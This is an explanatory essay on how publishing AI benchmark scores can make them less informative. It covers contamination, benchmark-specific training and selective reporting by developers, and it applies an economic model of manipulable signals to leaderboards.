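# Does publishing benchmark results make them less informative?

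## What a benchmark score tells its readers, and what can be disclosed about it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, explains benchmarks to journalists and policymakers as a type of standardised test. Each question or problem is called a test item, and a model's score is usually the share of items it gets right. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by score. The developer builds the model and the evaluator runs the test, but developers also run many tests on their own models and publish the results.

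DeepSWE, a programming benchmark from the company Datacurve, is a typical current example. According to the research group Epoch AI, it has 113 software tasks from 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. An AI agent, meaning a model that can run commands and edit files on its own, attempts each task in a sealed environment without internet access. A hand-written program then checks whether the software behaves as it should. Each agent attempts the full set four times, and the main score is the share of attempts that pass.

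Some leaderboards have no fixed questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines one of them, Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Chatbot Arena is not strictly a benchmark, but people read its ratings the way they read benchmark scores, and developers have the same reasons to care about them.

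Those 113 tasks are meant to represent the wider ability that people want from a model. In the standard definition, which Branford and Kraft quote in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a benchmark pairs datasets with a metric and represents "one or more specific tasks or sets of abilities". A score on the tasks can be a poor guide to the ability even when no developer does anything wrong. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of a model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real problems in open-source software. METR warns that taking this score to mean the model can fix 60% of such problems in practice can overestimate how useful it is, partly because an automatic grader accepts work that a project's human maintainers would turn down.

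Buyers, funders and regulators use benchmark scores to make decisions. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that developers promote new models with coding scores and companies choose their tools by the same scores. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US government's standards institute, NIST, lists procurement specialists and technical integrators among the readers of evaluation reports. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adds the news media, which carry scores to people who never look at a leaderboard. It also explains that buyers rely on scores because they often cannot assess a model's capabilities directly, and that regulators have to work from public signals and incident reports. In this subject, "the stakes" are what a developer gains when these people think better of its model.

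For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners in research, product development and policy. The practitioners were comfortable using benchmarks to compare models. A low score could stop them from deploying a model, but a high score did not guarantee that they would deploy it.

### Inflation and lost information

A benchmark score is informative to the extent that it improves a decision-maker's estimate of a model's real ability, or the decision based on that estimate. A score is inflated when it is higher than the model's ability warrants, but an inflated score can still be highly informative.

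Suppose three models would score 60, 70 and 80 if their developers did nothing special to prepare for the test. The table compares two ways the published scores might rise.

| Model | True score | Published score if each gains 10 | Published score if the gains are 20, 5 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| B | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| C | 80 | 90 | 80 |

When each model gains 10 points, every score is too high but the ranking is still correct. A buyer who wants the best model correctly picks C. If she knows that models typically gain about 10 points, she can subtract 10 from each score and recover the true scores exactly. If she doesn't know this, she will make a mistake only when her decision depends on the scores themselves rather than the ranking. For example, a hospital that requires a score of at least 75 would accept model B, whose true score is 70.

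The uneven gains inflate scores by less on average, a little over 8 points. But model A now ties with model C, and model B has dropped below both. A buyer who wants the top scorer has to pick at random between A and C, which gives her an expected true score of 70, the same as picking at random from all three. The correlation between true and published scores in this column is exactly zero. She can't correct the scores by subtracting the same number from each, because she would need to know how much each developer gained.

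A little notation makes the point general. Write a published score as s = q + m + e, where q is real ability on the scale of the test, m is the gain from preparing for the test and e is random noise. If the three vary independently across models, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real ability is

Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(m) + Var(e)).

Adding 10 to every m leaves this share unchanged. Scores become less informative when m varies in ways the reader cannot predict, especially when weak models gain more than strong ones, as in the last column of the table. Equal gains are harmless unless they push scores to the maximum of 100. If all three models gained 40 points, they would all score 100 and the reader could no longer rank them. Evaluators call a benchmark saturated when it no longer separates the best models.

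Koyejo writes in *Compass and certificate* that a benchmark can be "a bad thermometer and a good compass", meaning that it can show which system is better even if its absolute scores are unreliable. Which of these a reader needs depends on her decision. A researcher choosing between two training methods needs only the ranking. A regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough to release needs a meaningful absolute score, and she cannot try the system out on the public first, whereas a company can run a pilot. Rankings do seem more reliable than absolute scores under some conditions. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) finds that they hold up better when evaluators run only part of a benchmark to save money. That result is about leaving out tasks, though, and gives little reason to expect rankings to hold up when developers prepare for the test to different degrees.

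### Three routes to an inflated score

Manipulation here means hidden effort that takes resources and raises a score by more than it raises the underlying ability. This definition allows for some gain in ability because preparing for a test often teaches something real. A published score can overstate ability in three ways, one of which does not require intent.

Contamination means that a benchmark's test items enter a model's training data, so the model can recall answers that it should have had to work out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested a model from the Chinese company Baidu on one problem from HumanEval, an older programming benchmark. The model solved it and then wrote out the next four problems in the test with their reference solutions, including a spelling mistake in the original. Contamination can happen by accident, because developers train models on enormous quantities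 of text from the internet, but it still inflates the score.

In benchmark-specific training, a developer trains a model on a benchmark's kind of task or format without using the test items themselves, for instance by producing thousands of practice problems that closely resemble the real ones. This is also called "benchmaxxing" or "training on the test task". Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) stress in *Leaderboard Incentives* that it need not be cheating, since benchmark rules often do not forbid it and a developer whose rivals all do it has an obvious reason to do the same. It is hard to detect because there is no copied text to find.

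Selective reporting happens after training, when a developer tests many versions of a model, or one model on many benchmarks, and publishes only the favourable results. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models, under a policy that let some developers withhold their weaker results. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (quoted in Branford and Kraft).

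Selection alone can raise a developer's published score by several points. Suppose a developer tests 27 versions of equal ability, and the test's random error has a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the 27 scores will be, on average, about 6 points above the true value, even though the developer has not improved any version or altered any score. Less noise would help the reader in this case, because halving the random error also halves the gain from picking the highest-scoring version.

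Developers can also choose which benchmarks to report. *GardenBench* (2026) describes a convention of publishing a new model's results on the benchmarks where it does well and not disclosing weaker results.

### Five things that "transparency" can mean

Many people call for more transparency in AI testing, which can mean at least five different changes. An evaluator or developer can make almost any one of these changes without the others. A benchmark like DeepSWE is a convenient example for examining them.

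The evaluator could make the scores more precise by reducing their random noise, for example by running each agent through the 113 tasks forty times instead of four, or by writing more tasks. NIST has published statistical methods for measuring how uncertain scores are, with data from 22 leading models. According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), more testing is useful only if it addresses the uncertainty in what the reader wants to know. That depends on whether she wants a ranking or an absolute score, and on whether she cares about a model alone or together with the software around it. Greater precision also does not undo manipulation, since a perfectly precise test would still return the 80, 75 and 80 in the last column of the table above every time.

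An evaluator can also show the same scores to more people, for example by taking results it used to send privately to one buyer and putting them on a public leaderboard, where funders and journalists see them too. The scores contain just as much noise as before, but the developer has more at stake, because a good result now brings more customers and more attention.

Benchmark publishers can also release the test content, including the questions, answer keys and hidden checks. Outsiders can then look for faulty items and repeat the test, but developers can also train on all of the released material. To reduce this risk of contamination, *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of government AI bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends keeping questions or answers private. NIST has launched a testing programme based on held-out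 tests, whose content is hidden from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

A test's design can be separated from its content. The design covers what the evaluator wants to measure, how the evaluator builds and scores the test, and the evidence that the test works. For the SAT, the American university admissions exam, the College Board publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well results predict university grades, but keeps the live questions secret. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues argue that AI benchmarks should likewise have private content and public design. The scoring rule is harder to classify. They count it as content, but an evaluator can explain how it marks answers without revealing the answers. Keeping the design secret also causes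 problems, because whoever designs an evaluation decides which capabilities count and how much weight each one gets. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) examines this power.

The last kind of transparency concerns the developer's conduct rather than the test or its results: what data it trained on, how many versions it tested, which results it left out and how it ran the tests it reported. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, begun in 2023, tracks disclosures of this broad kind. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on tests of chemical and biological knowledge and found that their contents varied considerably.

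The economic result that prompts the worry about publication concerns only one item on this list, precision. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2020) models an investor who watches a startup's performance reports, and uses "transparency" to mean the signal-to-noise ratio of those reports. Past a certain point, the investor can learn less from more precise reports, because a weak startup works harder to inflate them. The investor sees the reports in every version of the model, and the study does not compare a published score with a secret one, or a public exam paper with a hidden one.

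The public argument about AI benchmarks is mostly about the other four. Truong and colleagues are concerned with content and design. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every result and allow no retractions, which concerns conduct. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to have an "audit trail" that includes checks for leaked items and a second score on any cleaner subset of the test. Someone could fully accept the theorem about precision and still support all of these proposals.

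The question of whether publishing benchmark results makes them less informative needs a separate answer for each kind of disclosure. The answer depends on whether the disclosure leads developers to manipulate more, or more unevenly, and, if so, whether decision-makers lose more from the manipulation than they gain from the disclosure. Economic theory and simulation can show that such a net loss is possible and under what conditions. Experiments that compare scores on a public benchmark with scores on a matched test, a new and unseen one of equal difficulty, can measure how far scores are inflated and whether the ranking has changed, but they seldom reveal what developers would have done had the scores stayed private. Leaderboard records show what developers do when a ranking is at stake. Some of the most useful evidence on the effect of publication itself is older and comes from outside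 AI, from schools, hospitals and restaurants whose scores became public.

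## The economic model in which a more precise signal teaches less

Ekmekci and colleagues, whose model of an investor and a startup appeared in the *American Economic Review* in December 2022, work out when more precise performance reports leave the investor worse off. Under those conditions, reports with almost no noise are worth about as little to her as no reports at all. (For AI benchmarks, read a buyer or funder for the investor, a developer for the founder and a stream of scores for the reports.)

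### How the model works

Economists call the investor the principal and the founder the agent. The agent is good if his business is viable and bad if it isn't, and only he knows which he is. The principal assigns a probability p to the agent being bad and revises it as reports come in, so a high p is a bad reputation.

Over a short time dt, cumulative performance X changes by

- dX = μ dt + σ dB if the agent is good,
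- dX = aμ dt + σ dB if he is bad.

Here μ is the average performance of a good agent (the "drift" of the signal), σ is the size of the noise and B is Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk. The good agent makes no choices, but the bad agent chooses a, his level of manipulation, at every moment, and the principal never sees it. At a = 0 the bad agent's average performance is zero, and at a = 1 it matches a good agent's.

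While the relationship lasts, the bad agent earns u + (1 − a)c per unit of time, so full manipulation lowers this by c. He earns nothing after the relationship ends. He discounts the future at rate r₁, and the model scales payoffs so that earning u forever is worth u.

The principal can end the relationship only at random times, such as board meetings, which occur at an average rate of λ. If time is measured in years, λ = 2 means two meetings a year on average. She gains from ending a relationship with a bad agent, loses from ending one with a good agent, and gets zero if she continues forever. She discounts future payoffs at rate r₂. The performance figures have no direct value to her, an assumption that fits a young startup whose early sales matter much less than whether the business can work at all.

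The precision of the reports is ψ = μ/σ, the signal-to-noise ratio. The principal's belief then moves according to

dp = −ψ(1 − a)p(1 − p)dB,

where dB now stands for the surprise in the latest report, meaning the difference between the performance she saw and the performance she expected, measured in units of noise. The minus sign is there because a pleasant surprise makes her think the agent less likely to be bad. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when she is most unsure and zero when she is certain.

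Precision affects learning through the remaining factor, ψ(1 − a). A good agent performs μ on average and a bad one aμ, so the gap between them is μ(1 − a), and dividing by σ gives ψ(1 − a). The direct effect of precision is to make this gap easier to see, but manipulation narrows it. If ψ doubles and the bad agent responds by raising a from 0.5 to 0.75, the principal learns as fast as before. If he raises a above 0.75, she learns more slowly than before, even though the reports are more precise.

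The *a* in this equation is the manipulation the principal expects, and in equilibrium her expectation is correct. She knows how much bad agents inflate their reports at each level of reputation and allows for it. She therefore isn't misled by high numbers, and all the damage comes from lost information.

Manipulation also never becomes complete, because her expectations are correct. If she expected a = 1, good and bad agents would produce identical reports, so she would ignore the reports. The bad agent would then incur c without any benefit, and would stop manipulating.

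### When a bad agent manipulates

By Theorem 1, the model has exactly one smooth equilibrium in which both sides act on the current belief alone. The principal picks a cutoff, p\*, and ends the relationship at her first chance when p is above it. If the bad agent is impatient, with a discount rate at or above a critical value r\*, he never manipulates, because manipulation hurts him now and helps him only later. If his discount rate is below r\*, he doesn't manipulate when his reputation is very good. His manipulation rises as his reputation worsens, peaks at the cutoff, and then falls back to zero.

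The critical value solves

r\*[√(1 + 8r\*/ψ²) + √(1 + 8(r\* + λ)/ψ²)] + λ[√(1 + 8r\*/ψ²) + 1] = 4λ(u/c + 1).

More agents are patient enough to manipulate when the principal can act sooner (higher λ), when reports are more precise (higher ψ), and when the relationship is worth more relative to the cost of manipulation (higher u/c).

Ekmekci and colleagues plot a case with r₁ = r₂ = 0.5, λ = 2, ψ = 1.5 and u = c = 1, in which ending the relationship gives the principal +1 if the agent is bad and −1 if he is good. The critical discount rate is about 1.47, so an agent with a rate of 0.5 is easily patient enough. He starts to manipulate when the principal's belief that he is bad reaches about 0.195, manipulates most at about 0.565, and gives up at about 0.633.

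Below 0.195 he is safe, and a slightly better reputation would gain him little. Above 0.633 his reputation is so poor that he would probably lose the relationship before he could repair his reputation. In between he tries to restore it, which the paper calls "scramble-to-rescue". He keeps trying even after his reputation crosses the cutoff, because the principal has to wait for her next chance to act, and a run of good reports could save him before then.

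Manipulation peaks at the cutoff, where the principal is about to change her mind, because a small movement in her belief there decides whether the agent stays. Good reports therefore help him more there than anywhere else. If she expected only a little manipulation, she would take the reports seriously, and inflating them would help him so much that he would do more of it. The two sides reach equilibrium only when she expects so much manipulation that reports hardly move her belief, so she learns least where learning would be most useful. In the plotted case, manipulation (a) reaches about 0.83 at the cutoff, and her belief moves at one-sixth of the speed it would if he did not manipulate the reports.

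The cutoff depends on how useful the reports are. With payoffs of +1 and −1, a principal who expected no further information would end the relationship as soon as p passed 0.5. The principal in this model waits until 0.565 because she might still learn something. When reports become useless, the cutoff falls back to 0.5.

### Performance rises before the end

Since the principal does not know which type she faces, the performance she should expect is an average over both:

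EP(p) = μ[1 − p + p·a(p)].

A worse reputation lowers this figure because the agent is more likely to be bad, but it can also raise the figure because a bad agent in danger manipulates more. According to Theorem 2, the second effect is larger just below the cutoff whenever the bad agent manipulates at all, if chances to end the relationship come often enough. The plotted case meets this condition. The table, calculated from the model's solution, shows the result.

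| Belief that the agent is bad | Manipulation if he is bad | Expected performance (good agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.195 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 0.565 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0.35 |

An agent about to be dismissed is expected to perform slightly better than one whom the principal thinks is 90% likely to be good. Someone who looked only at current performance could not tell the two situations apart, but the principal can because she remembers how the agent's reputation developed.

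Ekmekci and colleagues mention Theranos, Luckin Coffee and WeWork as real cases that seem to fit. These companies reported strong performance or kept expanding while doubts about them grew. Theranos, the blood-testing company, said in 2014 that its annual revenue was $100 million when it was about $100,000. These illustrations were picked because the companies collapsed, so they can't show how often strong late performance comes from a sound business.

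### What happens as noise disappears

In Theorem 3, ψ goes to infinity while everything else is held fixed. The principal then either learns the agent's type almost at once or gets nothing of value from the reports.

To see which, consider a bad agent who faces almost perfectly precise reports. If he doesn't manipulate enough, the principal finds him out more or less immediately. He then has no reason to spend anything on manipulation, so he collects u + c until her next chance to end the relationship. Allowing for discounting and for the random wait, that is worth

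r₁(u + c)/(r₁ + λ).

The alternative is to manipulate almost fully and stay. He then earns about u per unit of time, and if the relationship goes on indefinitely that is worth u. Exposure is the better option for him when

r₁(u + c)/(r₁ + λ) > u,

which simplifies to r₁c > λu, or λ < r₁c/u. The right-hand side is the threshold in the theorem, λ̃ = r₁c/u.

When λ is below λ̃, the bad agent would rather be exposed than manipulate fully. His manipulation stays below a fixed level less than 1 however precise the reports become, so ψ(1 − a) grows without limit as precision rises, and the principal finds out his type almost immediately. Her payoff approaches what she would get with full information, and her cutoff approaches 1 because she can wait until she is practically certain.

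When λ is above λ̃, exposure is too damaging for him. If his manipulation at the cutoff stayed clearly below 1 as ψ grew, the principal would soon identify him and he would end up with less than u, which he could have avoided by manipulating more. His manipulation a at the cutoff therefore approaches 1, fast enough that ψ(1 − a) goes to zero there and the principal's belief nearly stops moving. Her payoff approaches what she would get with no information, and her cutoff approaches the belief at which she would be indifferent if she expected to learn nothing more. The theorem does not cover λ = λ̃.

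The threshold depends on the principal only through λ, which reflects how quickly she can act. It is low when the agent is patient, when manipulation is easy and when he values the relationship highly, and in those situations near-perfect reports are useless to her.

In the plotted case, λ̃ = 0.5 × 1/1 = 0.5, and the actual λ is 2, far above λ̃. An exposed agent gets 0.5 × 2/2.5 = 0.4, while an agent who manipulates fully and stays gets 1, so he manipulates.

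Suppose the principal initially thinks the agent is equally likely to be good or bad. If she knew the agent's type, she would keep a good agent and end the relationship with a bad one at the first chance. Ending it with a bad agent gains her 1, which the wait for that chance reduces to λ/(r₂ + λ) = 2/2.5 = 0.8. The agent is bad half of the time, so full information is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to her. With no information, she gets 0 whether she keeps the relationship or ends it, because ending it is equally likely to gain or lose her 1. As noise disappears, her payoff approaches the 0 she gets with no information, not the 0.4 she gets with full information.

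Her belief still moves, and she learns a lot by any ordinary standard. Suppose she starts at p = 0.7. With nearly perfect reports, her belief almost at once either jumps to 1, with probability 0.4, or drops to about 0.5, with probability 0.6, and then stays there. (The average has to stay at 0.7, and 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.) She has therefore positively identified four out of every seven bad agents.

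But at 0.7 she was going to end the relationship anyway. Ending it without reading any reports is worth 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.32. With the reports, she gets 0.8 in the 40% of cases where her belief goes to 1, and nothing in the other 60%, where it goes to 0.5 and she is indifferent. That also comes to 0.32. If she starts below 0.5, her belief moves more and more slowly as it nears 0.5 and never crosses it, so she keeps the agent throughout, as she would have done without reports. In both cases the reports improve her estimate but are worth nothing for her decision, because her belief never crosses 0.5, the point where her decision would change.

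### The best precision is somewhere in the middle

At the other extreme, when ψ is close to zero, the reports are almost pure noise and the principal again gets her no-information payoff. At every precision in between, she gets strictly more, because a bad agent never manipulates completely. So when λ is above λ̃, her payoff rises from the no-information level as precision increases, peaks at some finite precision, and eventually falls back to that level. It follows that for any starting belief, there are two levels of precision such that the principal is worse off with the higher one (Corollary 1).

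The corollary does not locate the peak. Solving the model at several values of ψ, with the plotted parameters and a starting belief of one half, indicates how sharp the decline can be.

| Precision ψ | Manipulation at the cutoff | Principal's payoff | Her payoff if manipulation were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
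| 3 | 0.996 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| no noise (limit) | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |

At ψ = 0.5 the reports are too noisy for manipulation to be worthwhile. The principal's payoff peaks near ψ = 1, where the bad agent manipulates heavily, so some manipulation doesn't mean that reports are too precise. Raising ψ from 1 to 1.5 reduces her payoff by about a quarter, and raising it to 3, which halves the noise, removes about nine-tenths of what is left. The last column shows what an evaluator would forecast if she assumed that agents behaved the same way whatever the precision of the test. Her forecast would be about right at the top of the table and badly wrong at the bottom.

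Even when reports are far too precise, the principal's payoff in the table is never lower than it would be with no reports. The model therefore supports making reports noisier in some circumstances, but not abolishing them.

### Slow decisions and patient players

The principal can also avoid the bad outcome by reducing λ, so that chances to end the relationship come up less often. By Corollary 2, this can make her better off when ψ is large enough.

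With the same numbers and near-perfect reports, but chances that come every two and a half years on average, λ is 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5. A bad agent now prefers to be exposed, because he can expect to earn u + c for a fairly long time before anybody acts on the exposure. The principal learns his type almost at once, and her payoff is close to 0.5 × 0.4/0.9, or about 0.22, compared with about 0 if chances came twice a year. This is still well short of the 0.4 that full information and quick decisions would bring together, because she has to put up for years with agents she knows are bad. But she can't have both, because quick decisions lead the agent to hide.

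By Theorem 4, if both sides become extremely patient at comparable rates, the principal's payoff again goes to its no-information level, this time with the noise held fixed. If both discount at rate r and we measure time in units of 1/r, roughly the horizon they care about, each unit contains λ/r chances to end the relationship, and the reports over that unit have precision ψ/√r. Both quantities grow without limit as r goes to zero, so extreme patience is equivalent to near-perfect precision combined with very quick decisions, which is the bad case of Theorem 3.

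How much the principal learns depends on who is patient. If she becomes very patient while the agent's discount rate stays fixed, she can wait for as many reports as she needs and ends up with full information. If only the agent becomes very patient, he manipulates almost fully at and below the cutoff, and she ends up with no information.

Ekmekci and colleagues attribute this result to the principal's inability to commit. She would like to promise not to use every future report against the agent, but he knows she will act on what she learns. Economists call this a ratchet effect, in which an agent who expects information about himself to count against him later avoids revealing it now. The suggested remedies are deadlines, grace periods, pay or funding tied to performance, and fines large enough to make manipulation expensive.

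### How much depends on the details

*Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a much simpler model, which is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on details such as continuous time and random board meetings. An applicant's quality can lie anywhere on a scale. He chooses once how much effort e to put into a test, and effort is easier for better applicants. The principal sees a score s = e + ε/ρ, where ε is noise and ρ is precision, and approves or rejects him. Effort raises his score without improving his quality.

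A more precise test makes the principal more likely to reject bad applicants who made no effort and more likely to approve applicants who did make one. Both effects would help her if only good applicants made an effort. But effort also leads to approval more reliably, so some bad applicants who would otherwise have made no effort now make one. Once the test is very precise, further precision hurts the principal, because random mistakes are already so rare that removing more of them brings almost no benefit, while each improvement still leads more bad applicants to make an effort.

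The harm is milder than in the dynamic model. Very weak applicants still don't find preparation worthwhile, and a more precise test helps the principal distinguish them from good applicants. But the principal loses the ability to distinguish good applicants from moderately bad ones.

Si and Zhou also identify two changes that make the problem disappear. First, if the principal can commit in advance to a demanding standard, the extra applicants whom precision encourages are good ones, and more precision always helps her. Second, the problem disappears when the agent's reward rises linearly with his reputation. Approval is all or nothing, so effort helps an agent most when he is close to the threshold. With a linear reward, more precision still leads to more effort, but it never hurts the principal. The principal in Ekmekci and colleagues' model also faces an all-or-nothing choice, and the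 agent manipulates most at the threshold. I would not expect either paper's result to carry over automatically to a reader who uses scores to make many small adjustments.

### When the harm comes from conformity

Transparency can also hurt a principal even when nobody inflates anything. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2002) considers an expert who acts for a principal and wants to keep his job. Able experts differ from weak ones only in having better private information about the state of the world. The principal sees the outcome, and the question is whether she should also see what the expert did.

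Suppose a company hires an adviser to decide whether it should enter a new market, and able advisers are known for spotting openings that others miss. Choosing to enter then looks clever in itself. If the board can see the choice, an adviser who sees no opening is tempted to choose entry anyway. When this temptation is strong enough, in every equilibrium the adviser ignores his own information and does what people expect of an able adviser. The board gets worse decisions and finds it harder to tell good advisers from bad, since they all do the same thing.

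The argument depends on which fact the principal observes, not on noise or on any effort the adviser spends manipulating a number. Prat finds that seeing the action can do this damage when one private signal is much stronger evidence of ability than the others. He also finds that the risk falls as the principal becomes more likely to see the outcome too, because an adviser who only pretends to have spotted an opening is more likely to get a bad result.

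## Which of the model's assumptions hold for AI benchmarks

Ekmekci and colleagues wrote about startups, so their paper doesn't give the size of a benchmark or the speed of a software buyer. The translation to AI benchmarks that follows, and every calculation based on it, are inferences from their formulas, not results they report.

### From startup reports to benchmark scores

Precision, ψ, depends on the size and reliability of the test. If a system gets half of n independent items right, the standard error of its score is √(0.25/n), which is 5 percentage points with 100 items and 0.5 with 10,000. ψ measures, relative to this noise, the gap between a good developer's score and a bad one's when neither manipulates, so the same test can be more precise for some comparisons than for others. The table gives ψ when one new result arrives each year. Four independent results a year would double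 every value, because precision grows with the square root of the amount of evidence.

| Items in the test | Standard error (points) | ψ if the honest gap is 2 points | ψ if the honest gap is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 4 | 20 |

In the case that Ekmekci and colleagues plot, the principal does best near ψ = 1, which is about 25 items a year for developers 10 points apart and about 625 for developers 2 points apart. Nobody has estimated the economic model's parameters for AI, so these are not recommended sizes. Judging by these figures, though, ordinary benchmarks could be large enough for the problem to arise.

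Real benchmarks are often noisier than their item counts imply. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on training AI models cheaply, screens benchmarks for measurement quality. It keeps four that fall below its standard, including GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench, only so that readers can compare its results with other people's, and it warns against reading much into small differences on them. More data also doesn't remove every kind of noise. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), extra votes on an arena-style leaderboard reduce the error from sampling voters and matches, but not the error from relying on one automatic judge with one prompt. The paper projects that, at 3,464 votes per AI model, a developer who submits many variants and reports only the best gains 10 rating points under human voting and 41 under a single judge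 and prompt.

In the model, c is a developer's cost of gaming the test. Publishing the test content lowers c, because the developer no longer has to guess what the questions look like. The scoring rule also affects c. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) use results for 4,507 AI models on a suite of 24 tasks to work out how many tasks a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top. The median is 13 if the leaderboard averages scores and 22 if it ranks models by how often they beat the others on each task. Both figures assume that training on a task puts the model first on that task. An evaluator can therefore raise c by changing the scoring rule, without hiding any questions.

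However, Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, find that making a test harder to game can increase gaming where scores set prices, because a high score is worth more when the market trusts the metric. In their analysis, this never happens where scores only allocate a fixed set of places by rank.

The rate λ is how often buyers and funders get a chance to act on what they know. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to most developers' models, a buyer switches by changing one string of text. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) find in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that a leading model version loses half its share of revenue there within twelve weeks. Existing customers leave more slowly than this suggests, because the market grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year and much of the new spending went to newer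 models. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually ready to switch, and companies that have tested and integrated a particular version switch more slowly.

Other evidence on how easily users switch is mixed. In a survey for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% of 170 active users of chat assistants used at least two, which makes leaving one easy. *State of AI* (2026) describes a "glass slipper" effect, in which users whose needs a model fits early tend to stay with it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists chat histories and personalisation among the things that keep customers from switching, but concludes that a large enough difference in price and performance overcomes them. A value of λ = 2, or two chances a year to switch, is probably too low for software developers who buy through a marketplace and may be too high for a government department with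 a multi-year contract.

The last quantity comes from a variant of the economic model that Ekmekci and colleagues show is equivalent to the main one. In the variant, an outside "revealing event" occurs at rate δ, reveals the agent's type to everyone and ends the relationship. For AI, the revealing event is users finding out through their own work what a system can do. The agent's discount rate is r₁ = r̂₁ + δ, where r̂₁ is his ordinary impatience, so a developer who expects users to find out soon has less reason to protect its reputation for the distant future.

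### When extra precision would stop helping

Near-perfect precision reveals the developer's type only if λ is below the threshold λ̃ = r₁c/u, where u is what a manipulating developer earns while buyers stay. The table keeps u = 1, λ = 2 and ordinary impatience at 0.5.

| Cost of gaming, c | Revealing events per year, δ | r₁ | Threshold λ̃ | Near-perfect precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | destroys useful information |
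| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | reveals the type |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | destroys useful information |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | reveals the type |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 | destroys useful information |

The threshold rises when gaming is harder or revealing events are more frequent. In the last row, users find out the truth twice a year on average, but gaming has become so easy that precision is harmful again. An evaluator could cause a change like this by publishing the answer key of a very large test.

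The condition on cost is demanding. Rearranging the formula shows that precision reveals the type only if gaming would consume more than λ/(λ + r₁) of what a bad developer could earn without it. With λ = 2 and r₁ = 0.5, that is 80%. Training on benchmark-like problems seems very unlikely to cost a developer nearly that share of its income from a product. So if the other assumptions held and buyers moved fast, gaming most public benchmarks would cost too little to meet the condition, unless users also discovered the truth quickly.

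The theorem describes the limit as noise disappears, so it does not imply that a test with 10,000 items is worse than one with 1,000. The formula for the critical discount rate gives a little more information about finite tests. With δ = 0, a bad developer starts to manipulate when ψ reaches about 0.53 if c = 1, and about 1.04 if c = 5. Since ψ grows with the square root of the number of items, the test that is harder to game (c = 5) can be almost four times as long as the other before any gaming begins.

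### What developers know and can do

The economic model assumes that the agent's type is hidden and never changes. The first assumption holds for AI benchmarks because developers know far more than outsiders about their training data and discarded versions. The second holds if the reader is judging a released version, whose ability is fixed because its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, don't change. But the developer has finished preparing that version by the time its score appears, so the situation is closer to Si and Zhou's one-off test, where excess precision also hurts but less severely.

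When a reader is judging the developer, manipulation can continue from release to release, as the economic model assumes, but developers also improve. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses ratings from LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%. Developers also tended to improve most where they were behind. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. Some of this catching up could be gaming, since the ratings are the only measure of it. To the extent that the improvement is real, it weakens the economic model's result, because a weak developer can invest in becoming good instead of pretending to be.

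The model gives the good type no choices, but good developers manipulate their scores too. Chen and colleagues assume, more realistically, that every developer can inflate its score. If the good developer adds m_good points and the bad one adds m_bad, the reader learns from the difference μ + m_good − m_bad, where μ is the gap without gaming. If both game equally, the difference is μ, and precision helps in the ordinary way. The difference grows if better developers find preparation easier, as Si and Zhou assume. It could also come to reflect budgets, in which case a buyer learns from a precise score which developer has more money. So the failure of this assumption usually weakens the model's result, but it can replace one problem with another. Ekmekci and colleagues themselves consider a good agent who can choose his performance freely. Their original equilibrium survives, but there is also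 one in which both types perform at zero and the principal ignores the reports.

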